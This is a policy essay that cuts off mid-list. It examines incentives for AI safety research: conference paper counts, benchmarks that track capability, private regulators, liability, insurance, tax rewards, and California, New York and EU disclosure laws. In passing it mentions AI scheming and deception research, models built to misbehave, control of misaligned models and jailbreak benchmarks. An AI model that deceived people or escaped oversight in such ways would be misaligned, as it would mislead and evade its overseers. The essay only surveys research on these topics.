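NeurIPS replaced its compulsory broader impact statement with a checklist in 2021. The organisers had found that researchers wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*).

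| | 2020 statement | 2021 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Positive and negative effects | Possible negative effects, among other questions about good research |
| Place in the paper | A separate section | Wherever it fits best |
| Page limit | Did not count | Counted, but the limit rose from eight pages to nine |
| Opting out | Researchers could write "not applicable" | Researchers could answer "no" without being rejected for it |

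Most researchers left out the discussion of societal impact once it became optional. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found one in only 32.9% of NeurIPS 2021 papers. In a sample of 231 of these discussions, 26 proposed a way to reduce the harm and five put one into practice. If the sample was typical, about 17 papers in the whole conference, or 0.7%, put one into practice.

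The drop from about 90% to 33% suggests that one compulsory year had not created a lasting habit. But the page limit had also changed, so a paragraph on possible harm now took space from a paper's results.

NeurIPS still asks researchers about the societal effects of their work. By 2024 its checklist covered positive as well as negative effects and told researchers to point out any direct path to a harmful use, according to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). The question is still easy to answer without much thought. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" and notes that the introduction briefly mentions a benefit and that the researchers did not address any negative effects.

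This experience supports Baum's view that a rule achieves little if people do not share its aim. It is weaker evidence that rules backfire, because although some researchers complained on social media, none of these studies found that anyone did more dangerous work in protest. A dog owner who breaks the rule also risks a neighbour's disapproval, whereas a researcher who wrote two perfunctory sentences about society probably lost no respect from colleagues.

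### Counting safety papers

Safety research grew much faster later on, without any conference requiring it. In 2026, a team counted the safety papers at NeurIPS and two other leading conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML):

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
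| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The team used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers from those eight years by title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model also assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the work. The team published the model's reasoning so that others could check it.

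The boundaries between the classes are vague. A paper on false statements by chatbots could count as safety or as reliability, and the model classified papers using only their abstracts. An abstract may also overstate how much the paper contributes to safety.

Even a low error rate could matter, because so few of the papers are about safety. If the model had wrongly labelled 2% of the other papers as safety research, more than 1,000 of the 2,328 safety papers it found, nearly half, would be mistakes. The actual rate was much lower, at least for the early papers. Even if all nine safety papers from 2019 were mistakes, the error rate that year was only 0.3%. At the same rate, no more than about 40 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 would be mistakes.

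The error rate may have risen since 2019, because chatbot researchers now often mention safety even in papers about other subjects. The model may also have missed early safety papers that used different terms, which would exaggerate the growth. Neither error seems likely to explain a 25-fold increase in the share.

The count leaves out rejected papers, workshops, company reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

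### Growth beyond the dedicated funders

The team also searched the papers for mentions of safety organisations, training programmes and funders from a list, and used an AI model to check whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgement. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had at least one. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could obtain did (16%).

Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers with a link to an organisation specialising in safety grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew about 200-fold, from four to 804. The percentage for 2019 means little because one paper changes it by 11 points. The 804 unlinked papers in 2026 are better evidence that safety research has spread beyond the specialist organisations.

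The search probably missed links in some of those 804 papers, because it looked only for the organisations on the list, and only on each paper's first page and at the start of its acknowledgements. But for the 2026 share to match the 2019 level, the search would have had to miss links in about 380 papers.

The spread of safety research does not prove that researchers' values have changed. A paper with no link to a safety funder may still have had government or technology company funding. Researchers also had practical reasons to enter the field after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, because millions of people were using systems that anyone could test and attack. The biggest increase in the share of safety papers, from 1.5% to 4.2%, came in 2024, about when papers prompted by ChatGPT would have started to appear in large numbers. The share was 0.7% in both 2020 and 2021, so the impact statements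 had no visible effect on it.

It also does not show that dedicated funding was unimportant. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, 12 times as many as the next philanthropic funder. Early grants may have paid for the methods and training that later researchers used. If so, counting only the papers a funder supported directly would understate the funder's effect.

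### The wider count from Georgetown

A broader count gives a smaller share. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports that safety makes up about 2% of AI research, with about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO used a machine-learning model to search English-language AI articles of every kind.

ETO's share and the 8.3% cover different years, so they don't show that the leading conferences accept four times the share of safety papers. From 2019 to 2023, safety papers were only about 0.9% of those accepted at the three conferences, less than half of ETO's share. ETO's very broad definition of safety, which includes security and related concerns, probably explains much of the difference.

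The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found that the annual number of AI safety articles rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023. Its newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, show growth of 66% for articles with American authors, 365% for Chinese authors and 1,481% for Indian authors. Much of the growth therefore happened far from the American and British charities that funded the early field.

Academic rewards may have helped attract researchers to AI safety. The average safety article in ETO's earlier data had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A researcher who wants to be cited therefore has some reason to choose safety, whatever they think of the risks. However, a few highly cited papers can raise an average a lot, so a typical safety paper may have no such advantage.

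### Which subjects get published

The growth has been very uneven across subjects. These are some of the totals for 2019 to 2026:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Resistance to attacks | 298 |
| Supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 9 |
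| Models built to misbehave, for study | 5 |

There are 19 papers on interpretability for every one on scheming and deception, in which AI systems mislead people to pursue their own goals. Academics need problems they think are important, but they also need to be able to work on them, publish the results and get funding. In interpretability, a university group can study the internal workings of a small, freely available model and show that a new method beats an old one. Scheming is harder to study because it may appear only in advanced models that the group cannot examine, and reviewers have no agreed way to tell whether an experiment has captured it.

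The table somewhat exaggerates the gap. It assigns each paper only one subject, so a paper on detecting lies by looking inside a model may count as interpretability rather than deception. Deception is also a newer subject, with almost no papers in the early years, and companies often publish work on it in their own reports.

Surveys offer only limited help in deciding whether the balance is right. Most machine-learning experts in the survey Trout cited wanted safety research to have more priority, but that does not show which research to fund. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists in industry, universities and civil society to rate 105 areas of safety and security research by importance and by how much progress was possible. It warned that without such rankings, funders and newcomers may follow the most visible labs and crowd out more useful work.

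### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing AI models. Researchers have a professional incentive to improve their scores, because a better score helps get a paper published. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether higher scores on safety benchmarks show that a model is safer or only that it is more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

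They first took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capability score for each model, choosing the weights that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

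| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to produce harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
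| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could improve its scores on these simply by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on some of the others.

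The choice of formula can decide which of these a benchmark measures. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. For yes-or-no questions it splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p × (1 − p),

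where p is the share of answers that are right at each level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time, while another is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But the first model scores 0.21 and the second about 0.05, only because the second knows more. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. For a measure of calibration error alone, it was 20.1%.

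A safety problem can be important even if scores on it correlate highly with capability. Ren and colleagues argue that if a problem shrinks as models become more capable, safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. The correlation might arise partly because the companies with the most capable models do the most safety training. That can't fully explain it, since TruthfulQA scores had a 69.7% correlation with capability even among models that had not yet been trained as chatbots.

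Ren and colleagues argue that capability research gets labelled as safety research because people assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. Because of the last two reasons, stronger rewards for safety can produce more relabelling as well as more safety research. The conference figures may include some relabelled capability research. Without the 457 papers on alignment training, many of which may also make models more useful, the safety share for 2019–2026 would fall from 4.2% to 3.4%.

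### Later tests of the benchmarks

Two years later, a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly linked to capability than to other benchmarks for the same concept. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main results held for models from both before and after October 2024.

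One widely used test of bias describes Maria and John going to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with reasoning scores than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model.

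Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so these tests measured something distinct from general ability.

For AI agents, whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend on how researchers calculate the score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models' scores correlated with their general knowledge at 0.71 on one measure and 0.16 on another. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

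Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. They found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was only 0.02 across 18 models. They describe their work as exploratory.

A safety benchmark can measure something distinct from capability and still miss dangers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known risks their designers had specified in advance. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm. Researchers whose careers depend on scores on such benchmarks have little reason to look for new kinds of failure.

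Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. NeurIPS could add this to its checklist, and reviewers could verify a correlation more easily than a paragraph about societal impact. Reviewers would need to see which models the researchers had tested, because a selective choice of seven models could make almost any benchmark look independent of capability.

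## Regulatory markets, liability and insurance

Several proposals would have someone with money at stake judge whether an AI system is safe, such as a private regulator that could lose its licence or an insurer that pays for accidents. By contrast, a reviewer loses nothing by accepting a paper with a misleading safety benchmark. Other proposals would make AI companies pay for more of the harm they cause, or reward them for preventing it. Few of these arrangements exist yet, so most of the evidence comes from formal models, draft laws and other industries.

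### Private regulators that compete for clients

A regulatory market is a scheme in which licensed private regulators compete for clients while government sets the outcomes they must achieve. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, use commercial drones with facial recognition as an example. The scheme might work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum chance that a hostile user can break into a drone's software.
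2. Businesses and non-profits apply for licences to act as regulators. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every drone company has to buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which and can switch.
4. The regulator decides what its clients must do. It might demand certain security features, or run its own software to detect misuse.
5. The government checks the results, for example by trying to break into the drones. It can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fail.

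Regulators compete on price and convenience but are not supposed to compete on safety, because their licences require them all to achieve the same outcome.

Regulatory markets could create paying customers for new safety techniques. A private regulator that finds a cheaper way to achieve the required outcome can charge less and win clients. It can also use the technique for all its clients, which spreads the cost of research that no single AI company would pay for. Clark and Hadfield imagine OpenAI's safety team leaving to become a private regulator. They doubt that governments could develop the necessary tools alone, since Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion.

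A regulatory market would mostly reward cheap ways of meeting the government's targets. A private regulator would earn nothing extra by making its clients safer than the licence requires, or by studying a danger for which the government has set no target.

The main objection to regulatory markets is that private regulators will compete to be lenient. Clark and Hadfield discuss the credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate and gave high ratings to many of the mortgage bonds that collapsed in 2008. Clark and Hadfield answer that the government must monitor the regulators' results and be willing to revoke their licences. It would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and regulators would have a reason to report rivals who cheat.

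Government oversight of private regulators works best when the government can measure the outcome. For example, it can count car accidents and see which regulator's clients have too many. But if the target is a chance of catastrophe below one in 10,000 a year, the government can learn almost nothing about which regulator is lenient from several years without a catastrophe. Frontier AI also has few companies, and Clark and Hadfield warn that two or three are too few to support several competing regulators.

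### How to pay a private regulator

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled how a government should pay private regulators. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players try different strategies and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Their model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies.

Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing, which costs it 1 unit. In the main example, a good regulator catches a careless company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. The companies see which kind of regulator they have and then decide whether to be careful. A careless company is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but runs a 60% risk of a disaster that destroys its winnings. If caught, it has to slow down to half the speed of a careful company.

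Under a poor regulator, two careful companies would average 49 units each, while two careless ones would average 30. The careless companies would still stay careless, because one that became careful alone would lose the race and end up with −1. Under a good regulator, a careful company with a careless rival averages 39, because the regulator often slows the rival down. A company then does better by being careful, whatever its rival does.

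The government therefore wants good regulators, but it can't tell in advance which ones are good. Bova and colleagues compare two ways to pay them. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if an unsafe company gets past. With a payment of 1.2 units for each company, the regulators' profits are:

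| How companies behave | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Careful only under a good regulator | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. A good regulator frightens its clients into being careful, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then stops investing in good tests, and its clients become careless again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a good regulator still catches nobody. With vigilant payments, a good regulator keeps its money when its clients are careful, while a bad one loses it. The payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of good testing.

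In the simulations, companies under bounties behaved as if there were no regulation. Vigilant payments led many regulators, but not all, to invest. The first row shows one reason. Once companies are always careful, a low-quality regulator earns more than a high-quality one, so regulators put in less effort until unsafe behaviour returns.

Strict regulators can also do harm in this model by stopping companies from taking risks that would benefit society. A detection rate of about 60% came closest to deterring only the risks that weren't worth taking. Government testing with the same detection rate eliminated more of the unsafe behaviour but slowed far more useful work. Bova and colleagues find that this drawback matters little if AI accidents do enough harm to outsiders.

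The model leaves out the main worry about regulatory markets, that companies will look for a lenient regulator, because it assigns companies to regulators. Bova and colleagues expect that real companies would pay more for a favourable judgement. Vigilant payments also depend on the government having its own expert staff to find the unsafe companies that a regulator missed. In the model, a regulator can buy good testing for 1 unit, and nobody pays for research that might fail.

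### California's SB 813 and similar bills

When the idea reached legislatures, most of them left out the requirement to buy. California's SB 813 began in March 2025 as a plan for the state's attorney general to approve private certifiers. AI companies could choose whether to use one, and the reward for doing so was protection from lawsuits. Lawmakers then weakened that reward:

| Version | What a company gains from passing |
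|---|---|
| March 2025 | Immunity from claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | A presumption that the developer took due care, which evidence can overturn |
| Law signed in September 2026 | A court may take the audit into account |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) argues that immunity from lawsuits would leave certified developers with little reason to look for new dangers. For example, if a company noticed serious faults in certified software for driverless cars but put the cars on the road anyway, and one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also warned of a "race to the bottom", because certifiers that compete for business have a reason to lower their standards.

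Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will approve "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Hiring one is voluntary. Clark and Hadfield wanted the state to set the outcomes, but under this law the verifiers propose their own tests and measures. A verifier may charge the company it assesses but can't make its fee depend on the result. This helps, but a company that dislikes the result can still hire a different verifier next time.

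A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several earlier California bills that either lost their audit requirements before passing or never became law. Business groups argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. If they were right, SB 813 could make it easier to mandate audits later by establishing who is qualified to do them.

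Other states have also been cautious. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 that only orders a study of independent verification (Fathom, 2026). Connecticut approved a pilot programme in May as part of a broad AI law (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, 2026). The pilot allows up to five verifiers, and companies that pass verification can use the result as evidence if someone sues them. Lawmakers in Ohio and Minnesota have introduced bills to license verifiers.

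The Great American AI Act, a federal draft that two members of Congress published for discussion in June 2026, comes closer to a real regulatory market. It would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year. In July the same two members were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which also includes independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

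Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, has argued for a compulsory scheme where the danger is catastrophic. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it would keep verification voluntary for ordinary injuries and damage, and accepts that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory one. Fathom has an interest in the outcome, since it told California's senators that it was one of the few organisations qualified to be a certifier.

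Verifiers also need money and access. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to an article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website. That is a large sum for a non-profit, though small for OpenAI, and a verifier that relies on such gifts may hesitate to offend the donor. Anthropic has suggested paying evaluators from government money or a shared fund, which would make their next contract depend less on giving a favorable report.

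### Making companies pay for harm

Liability does not require a regulator to set a target. A company that must compensate the people it injures has a reason to prevent the injuries, and it can use its knowledge of its product to decide how. California's ordinary negligence rule requires people and companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

Negligence liability encourages companies to take known precautions more than it encourages them to fund research. Suppose a company takes every precaution that a court would expect, and its AI still causes $100 million of harm a year. A $20 million research project would halve that harm. The company isn't negligent, so it owes nothing and would save nothing by funding the project. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so this company would save $50 million a year by spending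 $20 million once.

Both rules fail when the damage is larger than the company can pay. In the earlier worked example, a firm worth $400 billion ignored most of the cost of a $20 trillion accident. A true catastrophe might also leave no one able to sue.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it still had the money, since an actual catastrophe could cause more damage than it could pay for.

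The size of the award depends on how common near misses are. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion and the company is worth $400 billion, so $1.6 trillion of the damage would never reach it. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, each should cost the company an extra

$1.6 trillion / 100 = $16 billion.

On average, the company then pays for all the damage it can be expected to cause. But if there are only four near misses for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $400 billion, which would bankrupt the company. Weil's method therefore suits disasters that usually follow many near misses.

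A court would have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ enormously. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, a $16 billion award would be 1,600 times the compensation. Large awards would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal needs reliable incident reporting.

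### Compulsory insurance

A government could make AI companies insure themselves against the harm they might cause, as most countries do with drivers. This has the greatest effect on small companies. A start-up with $50 million can't lose more than that in an accident, but if it must buy $10 billion of cover, its premium will reflect much more of the danger. The insurer can charge less if the company runs better tests, and can refuse cover if the company won't run them.

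Insurance also changes who benefits from research. Suppose one insurer sells a $10 billion policy to each of five labs, and each lab has a 0.5% chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer expects to pay out $50 million a year for each lab, or $250 million in total. Now suppose a $30 million research project would cut the risk at every lab by a fifth for a year. The project would save the insurer $50 million, but it is worth only $10 million to any one lab, so no lab would fund it alone.

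Insurers in other industries have funded safety research. American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs crash tests and publishes the results. Sharing the cost limits free-riding. A government could instead require insurers to contribute. A 10% levy on $250 million of annual premiums would raise $25 million a year, about two-thirds of what Britain's Alignment Project had raised by February 2026.

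Insurers struggle to price the risk of an AI catastrophe because they normally rely on past claims, and no such catastrophe has happened. Each new model may also behave differently from the last. If experts put the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss between 0.01% and 1%, the expected annual loss is between $1 million and $100 million. Insurers must also tell safer labs from more dangerous ones. If they charge both the same, insurance gives neither a reason to improve, and it may make them less careful because the insurer will pay for the damage.

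AI losses could also arrive all at once. Car accidents are mostly independent of each other, so an insurer with a million drivers can predict its total claims fairly well. A fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses on the same day.

For the largest labs, insurance can't do much about the limit that bankruptcy puts on liability. The insurance broker Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, at about $715 billion at the end of 2024. Anthropic was worth about twice that when it sold shares to the public. A company of that size can already lose more than insurers could pay, so the main benefits of a policy would be the insurer's inspections and a yearly premium for risks that managers might otherwise ignore.

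### What insurers sell and what they exclude

The insurance market has so far concentrated on smaller losses. Munich Re has covered AI performance guarantees since 2018. If an AI company promises its customers a certain accuracy and the system falls short, the insurer bears some of the cost. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London for businesses that face lawsuits over AI mistakes. These policies pay only if the system performed worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

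In January 2026, new standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for many American insurers, gave them the option to exclude injury and damage connected with generative AI from ordinary business policies. A business that relied on its general policy may therefore have to buy separate cover.

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance against new kinds of AI risk, which is less than three days of the company's 2026 revenue. Such insurance gives companies some reason to measure accuracy and reduce everyday errors, but little reason to study rare disasters.

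### Rewards in place of mandates

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes that governments reward safety work when they can't pass strict rules. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, suggests several kinds of reward:

| Measure | Model from another field |
|---|---|
| Tax credits for companies' safety research | Credits for developing drugs for rare diseases |
| Tax credits for customers who use certified AI | Credits for energy-efficient appliances |
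| Priority in government purchasing | Government orders for Covid-19 vaccines |
| A presidential medal and a public safety ranking | The Baldrige award for quality in business |

The credit for customers could also reach foreign companies, which would need certification to compete in the American market. Arbel also wants to let companies patent safety methods, as long as they license them to everyone at a modest price. A lab could then earn something from research that its rivals use, though even a modest fee might discourage some of them from using it.

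The comparison with drugs for rare diseases is useful because drug companies, like frontier labs, already had plenty of money. The 1983 Orphan Drug Act changed what they spent it on, and regulators have since approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. But a tax authority would find it much harder to check whether a research project is about safety than whether a drug is for a rare disease.

Arbel accepts that this is the most serious objection and proposes audits. He also argues that labs already have every reason to invest in capability research, so it would be irrational for them to divert a small safety subsidy to it. That may be true, but a lab could claim the credit without diverting anything, by describing research it was going to do anyway as safety work.

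A credit for safety spending can add little research even when labs claim it honestly. Suppose a lab spends $100 million a year on safety and the government offers a 25% credit. If the lab raises its spending to $120 million, the government pays $30 million for $20 million of extra research. If the lab changes nothing, the government still pays $25 million. A credit only for spending above the previous year's level would cost less, but the government would need reliable figures on safety spending, which labs don't publish.

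Arbel thinks prestige is harder to fake than a tax claim. An analysis for the US agency that runs the Baldrige award estimated that the award's benefits were about 820 times its costs. Workplaces in a voluntary American safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average, but workplaces that were already safe are the most likely to join, so the programme may not have caused much of the difference. A safety ranking for AI would need better tests, since many current safety benchmarks largely track capability.

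## Disclosure laws and the White House Accord of 2026

Governments can also require AI companies to manage their risks and explain how. California, New York and the European Union have adopted such rules, and six companies made related promises at the White House in September 2026. Together, these measures call for written safety plans, tests, accident reports and outside auditors, but none sets a minimum amount of safety research.

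### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes fine-tuning and other later training. A fixed threshold can miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If a lab halves the number of operations it needs, a model that once took 1.5 × 10^26 operations takes 0.75 × 10^26 and falls below the threshold.

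The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* places its main duty on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

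The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. OpenAI, with annualized revenue of more than $40 billion, takes in that much about every 13 minutes. Employees can also sue if their company punishes them for reporting dangers, and those lawsuits may worry managers more than the fine.

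SB 53 requires a company to implement its framework, which can make a voluntary promise enforceable by the state. OpenAI faced no legal penalty for giving its Superalignment team much less computing power than people expected. If a lab put a similar research budget in its framework today and then ignored it, the attorney general could sue. But each company decides what to promise, so the law also gives it a reason to leave out exact figures.

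The California Legislature weakened the bill shortly before passing it. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Some kinds of incident now have to be reported only if they cause harm, so the state may not hear about near misses that could show researchers how a model fails. Companies no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they use internally. They send confidential summaries to the state instead, although the Hugging Face breach showed that a model can do damage before anyone sells it.

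In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature says that it aims to increase transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The closest the law comes to funding research is a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing service for AI researchers. CalCompute could help university safety groups that can't afford enough chips, but the legislature asked a consortium only to design a framework for it.

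### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law still centers on a safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours of identifying them, and private citizens cannot sue under the act (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

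New York's penalties shrank even more than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. But a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, so New York could require stronger evidence of safety without passing another law.

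The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary, recognised way to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but still has to obey the act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a risk framework; report incidents | Have a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents |
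| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for the act's duties on these models, August 2026 for fines |
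| Closest thing to a research duty | None for developers; a plan for CalCompute | None; the new office can make rules | State-of-the-art testing |

For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion. The code also comes closest to requiring research. Signatories must use state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, so they can't rely on the same tests forever. But they can adopt methods that others have published, so the free-rider problem remains.

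### The federal challenge to state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order targets laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul approved the first version of the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. By mid-September 2026, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee in Congress that summer had reached the House floor.

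Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that New York's new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. This could spare companies from reporting the same incident under different rules. But until Congress or the courts decide whether the state duties will stand, a company may hesitate to build a large permanent team to meet them.

### How much the laws add

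Many companies wrote safety frameworks before any American law required them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Some may have been preparing for SB 53, but most risk management was still voluntary that year. A legal duty to publish a framework therefore probably changes little for companies that already had one.

The laws may matter more later by making it harder for a company to drop its framework when a rival pulls ahead. They could also force less careful companies to write down their plans for the first time. Whether either kind of company does more safety research depends on what regulators accept. The broader impact statements at NeurIPS showed that people may put little effort into a required document when it does not have to meet a quality standard.

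### What the White House Accord promises

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Many reports name Elon Musk's company as xAI, but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) and the White House's later statement name it as SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

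Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
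3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
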